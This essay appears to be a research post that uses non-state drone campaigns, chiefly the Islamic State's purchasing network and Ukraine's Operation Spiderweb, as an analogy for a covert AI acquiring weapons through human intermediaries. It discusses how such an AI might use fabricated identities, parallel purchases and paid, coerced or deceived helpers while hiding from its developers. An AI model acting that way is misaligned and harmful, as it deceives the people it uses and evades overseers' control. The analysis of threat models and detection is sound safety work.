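# Where non-state drone campaigns fail as an analogy for AI acting through human intermediaries

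## The comparison and what it is meant to show

A non-state drone campaign is the sustained use of armed drones by a group that is not a government, such as an insurgent movement or a criminal organisation. Most of these groups modify commercial drones to carry explosives. Haugstvedt (2024), a researcher at the University of Stavanger, dates the earliest recorded attack to 2006, when Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, sent three explosive-laden drones towards Israel. Israeli fighter jets intercepted all three. The number of groups with drones has since grown quickly. A United Nations rapporteur counted at least 20 in 2020. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), by the UN's counter-terrorism office (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, cites a later estimate of 65. Both figures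 include groups whose drones are unarmed.

The definition covers only sustained campaigns. The Guardian reports 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry's count rose from 61 to 333. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the conflict monitor ACLED showing that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, carried out 187 drone attacks in West Africa between 2023 and mid-November 2026. A single attack, like the one military defectors attempted on Venezuela's president in 2018 with commercial drones, falls outside the definition, although the attackers had to complete most of the same steps. A covert AI might need only one attack, in which case requiring a campaign sets the standard too high.

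People who worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose aims differ from those their makers intended, are often told that software can do little physical harm because it has no body. How much the lack of a body matters is disputed. The drone record helps with one part of the question by showing that an actor can get a lethal aircraft without a state's arsenal. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe insurgents in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger threatening jets and fuel depots with drones that cost a few hundred dollars. The counterterrorism adviser Niccola Milnes told them, "In the past, the state always had the monopoly of the sky."

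This raises the question of whether a covert AI could do the same. A covert AI is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and operators do not know about and would stop if they did. Nobody has publicly documented a covert AI trying to acquire weapons, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from armed groups, governments, criminals, and AI systems that were doing something else.

The comparison also has a limited scope. It works best for an AI of roughly human ability, which Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues would already be a problem. The record of human groups would be a poor guide to an AI vastly cleverer than people. The comparison also assumes that people still do most of the physical work. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, accepts that a single AI might scheme to outmanoeuvre humans, but he thinks catastrophe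 is most likely to come about in a world where AI systems already run factories and data centres and operate robots. AI systems in that world would rarely need a person to sign for a parcel.

### The stages

UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research divide the subject into acquisition, weaponization and deployment. That is too coarse for a comparison with software, because "acquisition" covers both an online order and the van that brings the goods. A finer division has seven stages:

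1. Design: someone chooses an aircraft and works out what it has to do.
2. Purchase: a buyer places an order with a seller, under some name.
3. Payment: money leaves an account that belongs to somebody and reaches the seller.
4. Delivery: a carrier hands the goods to a consignee, the person or business that receives them, and someone moves and stores them.
5. Assembly and testing: someone puts the equipment together and finds out what fails.
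6. Munitions: someone obtains explosives or other weapons, which ordinary shops do not sell.
7. Use: someone brings the aircraft within reach of a target and launches it.

Procurement covers every step from choosing an item to having it in usable form, including purchase, payment and delivery. The munitions stage then repeats those steps for goods that the law controls far more tightly.

An actor with only a computer can do the design and place the orders. It can usually make payments too, although banks expect a legally identifiable person or company behind an account. Delivery requires an address and somebody there to receive the parcel. Assembly, testing and the handling of munitions also need people on the spot. A pilot or a program can steer the aircraft from a distance, but somebody has usually put it where it takes off. Capable robots would change which of these steps need people.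 Rodriguez, introducing an interview, reports that one guest expects even superintelligent systems to be limited at first by their inability to act directly on the physical world, and then to put heavy resources into robotics.

An actor must get through every stage, so great skill at one does not make up for failure at another. Suppose, for illustration, that an actor has a 90 percent chance of getting through design and a 10 percent chance of getting through the munitions stage, and that the two are independent. Its chance of getting through both is 9 percent, and perfect design skill would raise that only to 10 percent.

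Some evidence suggests that the later stages are the hard ones for armed groups as well. Few of the governments that answered the survey by UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research reported that groups had turned drones into weapons, and surveillance was the use they reported most. This evidence is weak because only 21 states answered and nobody checked their answers, but JNIM's record in the Sahel is consistent with it. In the group's first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, it dropped two improvised bombs on a rival militia and neither went off. It carried out fewer than ten armed strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to ACLED data in La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026). JNIM had the aircraft more than a year before it had a working weapon.

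### The argument from analogy

The argument's first premise is that an armed group obtained and used lethal drones without a state's arsenal. Its second is that a covert AI resembles that group in the relevant respects. The conclusion is that a covert AI could obtain and use such drones too.

The first premise is sound on equipment but weaker on know-how. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa. The groups there that attract the most attention, Hamas and the Houthis, are backed by Iran. Groups that buy their equipment commercially are a better comparison, but some of them also had help. A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front, the separatist movement in northern Mali, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained its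 members in 2023 during a 30-day course outside the country. Kyiv rejects the accusation that it supports illegal armed groups in the region. If the spokesman is right, the separatists had no state arsenal but were trained by instructors from a country at war, so citing them as proof of what outsiders can do alone overstates the case.

The comparison depends mostly on what counts as "relevant respects". A resemblance is relevant if the group's success depended on it. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, attributes drone adoption to a combination of factors inside a group and enablers outside it. The outside enablers, such as cheap aircraft on open sale, are available to anyone who can order and take delivery. The inside factors belong to the group, and it is an open question whether an AI has any equivalent.

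Myanmar illustrates which of an armed group's advantages an AI might share. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) trace the rapid spread of drones among armed groups there to four things: commercial components, open-source knowledge, decentralised networks for sharing know-how, and improvised production. An AI could order the components and would probably absorb the open-source knowledge faster than any insurgent. It might join a know-how network if the members believed it was one of them. But improvised production requires people with tools in a workshop, and an AI could only advise them.

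The argument can fail in two ways. If the AI lacks something that the group's success depended on, the conclusion does not follow. If the AI has powers that no group had, the conclusion may well still hold, but the group's record is a bad guide to how fast the AI would move, how much it could acquire and how soon anyone would notice. The second failure mostly weakens the case of sceptics who infer from arrests and seized shipments that an AI would be caught in the same way, because that inference also depends on the AI resembling the group.

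The record also contains little about groups that tried to get drones and gave up, so we cannot use it to estimate how often attempts succeed. Purchasing is among the worst-documented parts of these campaigns. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine where the Sahel groups got their aircraft. Experts told them only that the groups bought commercial models, which smugglers then brought into the desert.

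### Three advantages and four handicaps

A covert AI seems to differ from an armed group in seven ways that affect procurement. The first three in the table would help the AI, and the other four would hinder it.

| Difference | What it means | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Design skill | The AI can work out things for which a group needs engineers or trainers | Inexperienced people who carry out expert advice, and the uplift they get: the gain over what they achieve without AI help |
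| Many identities | The AI can deal with companies and individuals through any number of fabricated identities, that is, invented or stolen personas | North Korean remote workers under false names, and an AI test of 2026 |
| Many purchases at once | Parallel purchasing: splitting acquisition among many apparently unrelated buyers who act at the same time | Unauthorized AI agents that acted in large numbers in 2026 |
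| No hands | The AI cannot carry, sign for, store or assemble anything | AI agents that hire people, through an online marketplace and for a shop |
| Traceable payments | Money has to come from somewhere, and it leaves records | The Islamic State's drone buyers, 2014–2017 |
| Dependence on recruited or deceived people | Each physical act passes through someone who may refuse, bungle it or call the police | The drivers in Ukraine's truck-launched drone attack of June 2025, and strangers recruited online for sabotage in Europe |
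| Need for secrecy | The AI has to hide from its own developers and operators as well as from the authorities | How long the unauthorized agents of 2026 went unnoticed |

None of the three advantages, including design skill, is as simple as it looks. The Azawad separatists first used one-way attack drones about ten months after their training. An AI would save a good deal of time if lack of knowledge caused most of that delay, but very little if the months were spent on practice and on getting equipment across a desert. The published account does not separate these causes.

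Parallel purchasing is partly a matter of degree, since armed groups also spread their orders. Rassler (2018) found in *The Islamic State and Drones* that the Islamic State bought from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Placing more orders can help the buyer, but it also raises the chance that at least one shows a red flag, a feature that should make a seller, bank or carrier ask questions. If each order has an independent 2 percent chance of showing one, a buyer who places fifty orders has a 64 percent chance of showing at least one. The consequences depend on whether a question about one order leads anyone to the other forty-nine.

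Secrecy may be the most lopsided of the seven differences. An armed group hides its purchases, but it publicises its attacks and survives its failures. JNIM could drop two duds in public and carry on to 187 attacks because nobody could switch it off. The developer or operator running a covert AI can switch it off, so a botched test or a talkative helper, which might lose an armed group one workshop or one courier, could get the AI shut down.

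### Human intermediaries

A covert AI has to use human intermediaries for whatever it cannot do itself. An intermediary is a person who performs a physical or legal act on behalf of someone who cannot or will not do it directly. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists four ways to get such help: paying, blackmailing, tricking, or asking. Each produces a different kind of intermediary. A paid intermediary acts for money. A persuaded one has come to think the act is worthwhile, or wants to please whoever asked. A coerced one acts under threat and has an obvious reason to go to the police. A deceived one acts on a false account of the job, which works only as long as the account fits what he sees.

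An intermediary's motive is separate from what he knows. He is witting if he knows the real purpose of what he is doing and unwitting if he does not. Deceived people are unwitting about whatever the lie covers, but a paid courier or someone acting under threat may be either. Knowledge can also be partial. A man who accepts cash to move a crate may be sure that the job is illegal but have no idea that it is part of an attack.

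People who help an AI may also not know who is asking. *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay that collects replies to the no-body objection, first lists possible helpers who are unaware that they are working for an AI, such as remote workers and outsourcing firms. It then lists people who think the AI is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm anyway. Someone in that last group could know all about the weapon and still believe that his client was human.

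An armed group needs far less of this. Its fighters and technicians know what the drones are for, and most of them share the aim. Nigeria tightly restricts civilian drone imports, yet jihadists attacked an army base in Borno state with several armed drones in January 2026. Malik Samuel, a researcher cited by La Nouvelle Tribune, says such groups get the aircraft through their own smuggling networks across porous borders, and that foreign fighters helped to train them. The groups built those networks over years through shared territory and personal trust, and a covert AI would have no existing ties to them.

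## The Islamic State's drone buyers, 2014–2017

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that declared a caliphate in Syria and Iraq in June 2014, left the fullest public record of how an armed group buys drones. Its bombing campaign was short. In October 2016 a bomb hidden inside a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the drone, the group's first known killing of this kind. Rassler reports that by the spring of 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. In September 2017 there were seven reported sightings. An American general recalled a 24-hour period in the battle for Mosul when 70 drones flew, 12 of them overhead at once. Military officials believed the bombings killed more than a dozen people in all, and a surgeon in the city estimated that his hospital was taking in at least ten wounded people a day.

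Two studies reconstruct the Islamic State's drone purchases. Rassler's study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point starts with the buyers and relies heavily on evidence from an American terrorism case. Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) starts with goods that investigators had photographed in captured workshops and stores, and traces them back through sales records, bank records and interviews. The studies are not fully independent, because both take much of their information about the central buyer, Siful Haque Sujan, from the same court case. Conflict Armament Research also spoke to firms that had sold to him and obtained some of the emails.

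### Invented directors and invented staff

Sujan was a Bangladeshi who ran computer businesses in Wales with his older brother, Ataul Haque Sobuj. The main one, Ibacstel Electronics in Cardiff, sold till systems to restaurants and shops. Rassler counts five British companies with variations of the name IBACS, plus an office in Dhaka, though he could tie only two of the five to the purchases. According to the FBI, Sujan travelled to Raqqa, the group's headquarters in Syria, in mid-2014. *The Only Islamic State-Funded Plot in the U.S.* (Hughes, 2018) describes how Sujan kept the Cardiff business going after this trip and used it as a front company, a registered business that makes purchases look ordinary.

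Between October 2014 and August 2015 the network ordered equipment from at least nine companies, which Rassler places in the United States and Canada. Many of the orders were small. Conflict Armament Research lists orders of £70, $380 and $1,370. On 24 March 2015 Sujan spent $1,376.09 with one seller and placed the same order eleven more times that day, sometimes under different names, for a total of more than $16,000. The network's largest known single purchase cost about $18,000. Rassler thinks the purchases were probably legal. The goods were on sale to the public, and the country they were shipped to did not restrict who could receive them.

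In July 2015 a second front company appeared at Ibacstel's address. Its listed directors and shareholders, "David Soren" and "Peter Soren", did not exist. Companies House, the British company register, did not check whether directors were real people, and it did not announce until September 2020 that the government would legislate to require this. The new company's website offered aerial surveillance and industrial machinery, presumably because suppliers might have found it odd for a seller of restaurant tills to buy aircraft parts. Three invented employees, "Brian Vincer", "Vijay Subramanian" and "Peter Nix", discussed technical and business questions with suppliers by email.

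A handful of people, without AI, ran at least five fabricated identities and a company to house them. An AI's advantage here is one of degree, since it could run five hundred such identities as easily as five and would probably keep their stories straighter. That might have helped, because some suppliers ended their contracts early after growing suspicious about who the company was and what it wanted. But Conflict Armament Research does not say what made them suspicious. Better emails would have kept the contracts if the cause was clumsy correspondence, but would have changed little if it was the payments.

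The payments were also odd. The network paid by bank transfer from Ibacstel's British account and through PayPal accounts, one belonging to Sujan's brother and another to the non-existent David Soren. Conflict Armament Research has no evidence that the brother knew about this use of his account. For the $18,000 purchase, the buyers told the seller to expect money from Britain or Hong Kong, but it came from the Turkish bank account of a luxury car-hire firm in Istanbul. Conflict Armament Research found no sign that the firm or its owner knew what the money was for.

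### One address near the border

Sujan's network could email sellers under the names of invented employees, but it needed real people to receive the parcels. Many of its orders went to a small mobile-phone shop on the first floor of a shopping centre in Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State then held. Some sellers shipped straight to the shop's owner, and at least one shipped to his brother at the same address. One order went to Cardiff first, and a courier then took it to Şanlıurfa. The consignee hardly changed, although the names on the order forms often did.

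Conflict Armament Research calls such a place a choke point, meaning a person, place or step through which many separate supply lines must pass. Besides receiving drone parts, the phone shop ordered six tonnes of an industrial material from an Istanbul distributor for around $18,000, and never ordered from that distributor again. Investigators later found more than a hundred drums of the same product, from the same distributor, at six weapons sites across Iraq. The distributor had not recorded which drums went to which customer, so nobody can prove that the shop's order supplied those sites. A second family in the area had links to the purchase of two other bulk goods that the group used in its weapons. Its members also deny any involvement with the group, and Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that they knowingly supplied it.

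Unrelated supply lines met in one district because of the border. A document attributed to the Islamic State's border security department describes established smugglers who paid local Turkish officials to let goods through the border gate. Procurers therefore needed people near the gate who could receive shipments and hold them until the smugglers were ready. Conflict Armament Research could not verify who had handled the document before it surfaced, although its format matches other Islamic State documents.

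It is still unclear whether the phone shop's owners knew who they were serving. Turkish police arrested the owner, two of his brothers and four other men in July 2015, after four months of surveillance, and prosecutors charged them with membership of an armed terrorist organisation. The trial opened in February 2016, but Conflict Armament Research does not report a verdict. One brother told its investigators that he spent 17 months in prison and was released because his sales records and client lists cleared him. He said that the shop had never sold to the Islamic State and that someone else may have been buying in the shop's name. He also said that he did not remember the transactions and had never heard of Sujan or his companies.

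He also pointed out that the network placed an order for delivery to him by name on 30 July 2015, when he had been in custody for about nine days. The timing is consistent with his account that he had no dealings with the buyers, but it is equally consistent with the buyers not yet having heard about the arrests. Conflict Armament Research takes no side beyond stating that it has no evidence that these families were witting accomplices.

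The published evidence does not settle whether the shop's owners knew they were supplying a weapons programme, and this uncertainty is important to the comparison with a covert AI. If they did not know, then a sustained weapons programme got some of its supplies through unwitting people, and a covert AI could hope to do the same. If they did know, the group relied on trusted local allies at the bottleneck in its supply chain, and an AI would have to find and persuade such allies.

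The case also shows that tracing buyers by name can easily lead to the wrong people. In November 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned two men in Şanlıurfa as procurement agents for the group (Long War Journal, *U.S. designates ISIS-supporting brothers based in Turkey*, 2019). Conflict Armament Research compared the published dates of birth and identity numbers with Turkish census records and concluded that the two were probably relatives of the phone shop's owners who shared their names. Four months before the sanctions, one of the two had obtained a court order changing his surname so that people would stop confusing him with his cousin.

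### What a seller could have noticed

Conflict Armament Research sorts the red flags in these transactions by the party or step that shows them.

| Where the flag appears | What should prompt a question | An instance from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Client | A new or one-time customer, an unusually large order, goods unrelated to the business, sudden changes to the job, no contact by voice or video | A phone shop orders six tonnes of an industrial material |
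| Payor | No link to the client, an unexpected country, an unrelated business, a payment method with weak identity checks | A car-hire firm in Istanbul pays for a British company's equipment |
| Consignee | No link to the client or payor, an unrelated business, an address near a war zone | A British seller of till systems has aircraft parts sent to a phone shop near the Syrian border |
| Logistics | A route into or beside contested territory | Unusually large shipments go to a border crossing, for customers who can only reach their own city through land held by the Islamic State |

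Each seller saw only its own order, not the pattern that looks obvious in the table's last column. Most of the flags also have innocent explanations. Many legitimate customers deal only by email, and relatives buy things for one another. Conflict Armament Research accepts that no single flag would have exposed the network. It adds that the most revealing flags were often visible only to the regional distributor, so manufacturers could have pooled everything they knew and still missed the connection between the families.

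Rassler is more critical of the sellers. He thinks twelve identical orders in one day, all bound for a city next to the Islamic State's territory while the group was in the headlines, should have prompted a closer look. He proposes that companies or a neutral third party screen orders automatically, much as banks screen for money laundering. Screening would help with the twelve orders, which went to one firm, but less with a £70 order that another firm had received two months earlier.

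Checks stopped two shipments. In March 2015 a seller cancelled an order because its rules required delivery to the PayPal account's address in Britain and the buyer wanted the goods sent elsewhere. That summer Turkish authorities held a parcel from California and later sent it back. Neither study reports that either incident led anyone to the rest of the network. A buyer who loses one small order can place another, so the checks protected people only from the goods in those two orders.

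### How the network came to light

American investigators found Sujan's companies through a payment unrelated to drones. According to Hughes, someone in Egypt wired $1,000 to a convenience store in Maryland in May 2015, and FBI agents watched a newspaper deliveryman, Mohamed Elshinawy, collect it. (WTOP (2018), citing court records, says that he came to the FBI's attention only in July.) The Islamic State had sent Elshinawy a total of $8,447.23 to carry out an attack in the United States, though he told the agents that he was swindling the group. Much of the money came through Sujan's companies, which disguised the payments as purchases of printers. Prosecutors issued more than 300 subpoenas to trace the people and firms behind the money. Elshinawy pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The evidence in his case included the list of equipment orders that both studies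 use.

A traceable payment did expose the network, but it was a terrorist's wages. If Sujan's companies had bought only equipment, the FBI would have had no $1,000 transfer to follow. The case therefore gives little idea of how likely anyone was to notice the equipment purchases alone. The Turkish police had begun watching the phone shop's owners even earlier, in about March 2015, but Conflict Armament Research does not explain why.

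The network collapsed over a few days in December 2015. Police in Bangladesh raided the Dhaka office and arrested at least five people, British police arrested a director of two of the companies, and the FBI searched Elshinawy's house. On 10 December an airstrike by the American-led coalition killed Sujan in Raqqa.

Captured drones are a second source of evidence about the buyers. Every commercial drone has a serial number, so an investigator can ask the manufacturer which distributor received it, then ask the distributor who bought it, and so on down the chain. Conflict Armament Research documented 28 quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, that Iraqi forces had taken from the group between 2016 and 2019. It traced seven to distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan, but could trace few of them further. One drone came from a consignment of 150 sent to a company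 in Dubai, whose small electronics shop sold them one at a time for cash and kept no record of buyers or serial numbers.

Rassler describes another drone that a customer bought through an Indian website in August 2016. Someone activated it in November, apparently in Britain, although the user may have disguised the location, and it turned up in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar soon afterwards. Investigators can trace a drone this way only after it has flown and they have recovered it. Tracing can help close a supply line that is still running, but it comes too late to stop the attack that produced the evidence.

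### The arrests came before the peak

The Islamic State's drone purchases left many traces. In 2015 police in several countries arrested people in the purchasing network, and an airstrike killed the man at its centre, but the bombing campaign peaked more than a year later. The case is relevant to AI because people who doubt that an AI could secretly acquire weapons often point out that purchases leave traces.

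This is weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that traceability protects people, because of what Sujan was buying. An FBI agent told Rassler that the 2014 and 2015 orders were for a project to counter the sophisticated drones that the United States and others were flying over the group's territory. Hughes also writes that Sujan mainly bought equipment for tracking aircraft. Neither study connects any captured bombing drone to one of his orders. The 2015 arrests may have damaged the project Sujan was supplying without affecting the quadcopters, which other people were buying elsewhere.

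The evidence that other people were buying is strong. Rassler's total of at least 16 selling companies combines two lists with no company in common, the nine that sold to Sujan's network and seven that sold drones later recovered in Iraq. He offers several explanations, including that the group changed suppliers over time and that it ran several networks, perhaps in isolation from one another. In February 2018, *Treasury Sanctions ISIS Facilitators Across the Globe*, a U.S. Department of the Treasury release, alleged that a front company in Ankara had been involved in more than $500,000 of drone-related transactions for the group in early to mid-2016, over fourteen times Sujan's two largest known purchases combined. The Treasury published the allegation without the underlying evidence. If the allegation is right, the group was spending far more on drones a few months after the arrests than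 the exposed network is known to have spent before them, and the company went unsanctioned for well over a year after those transactions.

Sujan's brother also rebuilt part of the exposed network. He set up a new technology company in Spain and another in Bangladesh, which employed many of the former Dhaka staff. Spanish police said that he used the same suppliers, contacts and customers as before. Rassler writes that he moved several months before Sujan's death, while the BBC's *Cardiff man jailed in Spain for terror offences* reports that he fled afterwards. Police arrested the brother in September 2017, and Danish police arrested another man the next day on suspicion of shipping drones to a middleman in Turkey. A Spanish court later sentenced the brother to seven years for financing and supporting terrorism but cleared him of belonging to a terrorist group.

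By the time of those arrests, reported drone sightings had already fallen to seven for the month, so the arrests cannot explain the decline. Military force is a better explanation. During the summer, American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders whom the US military held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones, and Iraqi forces had retaken Mosul. One manufacturer had also used software to stop its drones from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria, though a skilled user could probably have got around this.

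Tracing works only if someone is able and willing to act on it. Peter Neumann, a security scholar at King's College London, says in DW's *Study shows how IS built arsenal in Middle East* (2020) that Turkey at first left the Islamic State alone because the group was not attacking Turkish targets and was fighting the Kurds, whom Turkey was also fighting. He says this changed only around 2015. Sujan was in Raqqa, where no police force could reach him.

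A covert AI would have no such refuge from its developer once it was identified, but investigators might get no further than a shell company or a helper who did not know whom he was working for. The delay is a more serious problem. About nine months passed between the first known order and the first arrests in Turkey, and about fourteen before the raids of December 2015. Those interventions would have hurt an actor that needed a steady supply for a long campaign, but an actor that needed only a single delivery would have received it long before.

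### Simple drones and failed ambitions

The drones that caused the damage were shop-bought quadcopters with a cheap release mechanism. An earlier study by Rassler and two colleagues quotes a description of it as something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together". Operators dropped whatever small munitions they had and changed the design when one kind ran out. The group needed aircraft, munitions, and people who had practised with both. A lack of the kind of design skill an AI might offer did not hold the programme back.

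The group's more ambitious plans went badly. In August 2015 "David Soren" bought technical drawings from an American hobby company for a much larger and faster drone. Two years later a clearance team in a Mosul hospital complex found home-built hardware for an aircraft of that class but of a somewhat different design. Soot inside the hardware and the lack of heat damage outside suggested technicians had tried to start it and failed. Sujan's tracking project also hired software and hardware contractors in North America and Asia. His company told them the system was for following weather balloons, and later that it was for monitoring crop-spraying. Conflict Armament Research has no evidence that anyone finished the system.

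An AI with real engineering ability could have written the tracking software itself, without hiring contractors who might grow suspicious. A better design might also have fixed the stalled engine, but this is less certain because the fault may have been a poor weld, which someone on the spot would have had to find. Ambitious designs also require buyers to deal with specialised firms, which have few customers and tend to ask what the product is for. The suppliers who walked away from Sujan's network were working on the tracking system, whereas nobody asked such questions when the network bought over the counter in Dubai. Greater design skill may therefore lead an AI towards projects in which purchases are harder to hide, while the simple drones that worked best for the Islamic State required little of that skill.

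### What the group could not buy

The two studies seem to disagree about how much territory mattered. Rassler calls the group's control of land and cities a "critical enabling factor". Conflict Armament Research writes that the supply chains it examined did not rely on territorial control or captured goods. Goods made in Europe and Asia reached the group's workshops in as little as six months, and the group depended on outside resupply until at least 2016.

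Much of the disagreement disappears when buying drones is treated separately from arming them and training pilots. The group didn't need to hold Mosul to order a quadcopter online, but it used seized factories and machine tools, and weapons from captured military sites, to turn its stock of quadcopters into a hundred bombings a month. Iraqi forces in Mosul recovered flight forms that fighters had filled in during 2015, which include checklists for before and after each flight and a box marked "bombing". The group was therefore training pilots, on land where no police force could interrupt them, for at least a year before one of its drones killed anyone.

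Conflict Armament Research may understate how much territory helped the Islamic State, even with purchasing. Its evidence shows goods gathering near a border gate where the Islamic State controlled the far side and had a department to manage the traffic. A smuggler bringing goods to that gate had to worry about officials on only one side. A buyer with no land could still order, pay and find a consignee, but the goods would then be in someone's shop in a country with a functioning police force, and every later step would have to happen there too.

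A covert AI would be in that position from the beginning. It would have no captured arsenal, and any workshop or testing ground would belong to someone who could be questioned about it. The Islamic State now works under similar conditions. Shafaq News' *ISIS member sentenced to life over drone attack plot in Baghdad* (2026) describes a man who had turned his home into a drone workshop and, according to prosecutors, planned attacks in the city in 2024. Investigators found the drone, and an Iraqi court gave him a life sentence. We can't tell from one case how many others escape notice, but a man working at home resembles the kind of helper an AI might find more closely than the Mosul factories did.

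## Ukraine's truck-launched drones of June 2025 and the drivers who did not know

It remains unclear whether the people who received the Islamic State's goods knew whom they were supplying. The evidence is better for the truck drivers in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. Five men drove armed drones across Russia, and the published record strongly suggests that none of them knew what the cargo was for. A state agency, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), planned and ran the attack with trained staff and the president's personal supervision, so it was not part of a non-state drone campaign. It is a useful contrast because the SBU deceived the drivers but relied on people who knew the truth for most of the other jobs.

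### The attack and the damage

The SBU says it prepared for more than a year and a half and attacked four airfields simultaneously with 117 drones. About 150 drones had entered Russia, according to Economist figures cited in Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025). Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the SBU had also targeted a fifth base, but that this strike failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

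Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Security Service of Ukraine first claimed, in *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia’s rear*, that the drones "hit" 41 aircraft and did more than $7 billion of damage. In *June 1, 2025*, a page looking back on the operation, the agency calls all 41 "destroyed". But President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters three days after the attack that half of the 41 were beyond repair, according to Daily Sabah.

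Outside estimates are lower still. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) cites two American officials who estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and around ten destroyed. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, used officials' statements and analyses of imagery to estimate that eleven bombers and a cargo plane were destroyed, all at two of the four bases. Russian investigators valued the damage at 2 billion roubles, or about $24 million, roughly a three-hundredth of Ukraine's figure. Both governments had reasons to skew their figures. Even by the lower American estimate, the loss was serious, and the officials who gave that estimate called the attack highly significant.

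### What the drivers believed

The drivers were 47 to 62 years old and came from Chelyabinsk, an industrial city near the Urals. Each thought he was delivering prefabricated houses. Mediazona spoke to the family of one driver, Mikhail Ryumin, and to a friend of another, Vasily Pytikov. The two men had heard about the job at a truck stop. Their new employer, Artem Timofeyev, paid them 50,000 roubles (about $600) a month for two months while they repaired the used trucks they would be driving. This was their first delivery for him. Other drivers did not work for Timofeyev and knew him only as a customer who had ordered transport, according to The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026). Pytikov's friend, who had hauled similar cabins for almost eight years, said he would have taken the load too.

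Ryumin was dozing in his cab when the drones took off. He rang his wife, who told him to call the police. The surviving drivers say they called the police and tried to bring the drones down.

In an interview reported in Ukrinform's *Zelensky on Spiderweb operation*, Zelensky said the drivers "didn't know anything". Ukraine would have had reason to say the same about real agents in Russian custody, so the behaviour of the Russian authorities is better evidence. Investigators charged the four surviving drivers with terrorism and compiled more than 90 volumes of material. Meduza's *Moscow court frees four truck drivers unwittingly used by Ukraine* (2026) reports that a senior prosecutor then refused to approve the indictment because he found no direct evidence of guilt and too little circumstantial evidence. A Moscow court released the men on 16 September 2026, after more than 15 months in detention.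 A Russian prosecutor had little to gain from leniency towards men accused of helping Ukraine to bomb air bases, so his refusal carries some weight, though it is not an acquittal. The investigators are contesting the decision, and Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that the drivers must stay in Moscow in case they are summoned.

One driver saw the drones in his load before the attack and phoned Timofeyev, who was working for the SBU, in alarm. According to Charter 97's *Polygraph, Legend And Escape* (2025), Timofeyev pretended to know nothing about them while officials in Kyiv hurriedly worked out an explanation. They told the driver that the drones were for monitoring wildlife. He had not noticed the explosives, and he believed them. In Euromaidan Press' *Russian Easter vodka binges delayed Ukraine’s covert bomber-killing drone strike, SBU reveals* (2025), SBU head Vasyl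 Maliuk says that a bonus payment helped. The driver still did not know what the drones were for, but he knew that he was carrying cargo nobody had told him about, and the operation survived because he called his boss instead of the police.

### Who had to know

Most of what the public knows about the other roles comes from a December 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Forces News' *Op Spiderweb* and several other outlets have retold. The investigation relies heavily on people who took part, who have an interest in making the SBU look good, but its account of who did what is detailed enough to separate those who knew about the operation from those who did not.

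| Work | Who did it | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Driving the trucks | Five hired drivers | They thought they were delivering houses; one also knew there were drones |
| Letting shipments into Russia | Corrupt customs officials | Probably that something was irregular; no published account suggests they knew of the attack |
| Setting up firms, renting premises, buying trucks, hiring drivers | Artem Timofeyev and his wife Ekaterina | The purpose |
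| Assembling the drones | The same couple | The purpose |
| Screening the drivers and directing the work from a distance | SBU staff | The purpose, although only a handful of people knew the full plan |
| Flying the drones | SBU pilots | That they would be attacking something; they learned the target at the last minute |

Nasha Niva describes the Timofeyevs as a former DJ and a tattoo artist who had taken part in Ukraine's 2014 protests and had lived in Chelyabinsk since 2018. The SBU brought them to Lviv, in western Ukraine, and gave them polygraph tests before giving them the job. When they returned to Russia, the Federal Security Service (FSB) questioned them for three hours, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. They still went ahead with the operation, and four days before the attack they crossed into Kazakhstan, posing as tourists.

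### What an actor with no members could replace

A covert AI could probably do much of Timofeyev's work as a manager. He dealt with the drivers partly by phone. When Ryumin called to ask for money to repair his broken-down truck, Timofeyev said he was in China. An AI could make such calls, schedule deliveries and pay wages if it had the money. It could probably have invented the wildlife story as quickly as Maliuk's staff did. It might have more trouble choosing the drivers. The SBU wanted men who were "reliable but not inquisitive", in the Wall Street Journal's phrase, and checked that none had links to the Russian security services. The published accounts do not explain how. An AI could read what people post about themselves, but it would not have an intelligence agency's files or informants.

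Renting a warehouse and buying trucks are legal, and landlords and sellers usually want to deal with a real person. That person would not necessarily have to know about the plan. Timofeyev's firm had trucks and paid employees, and someone hired to run its office might have taken it for an ordinary haulage business, as the drivers did. This is a guess, since no such person appears in the published accounts.

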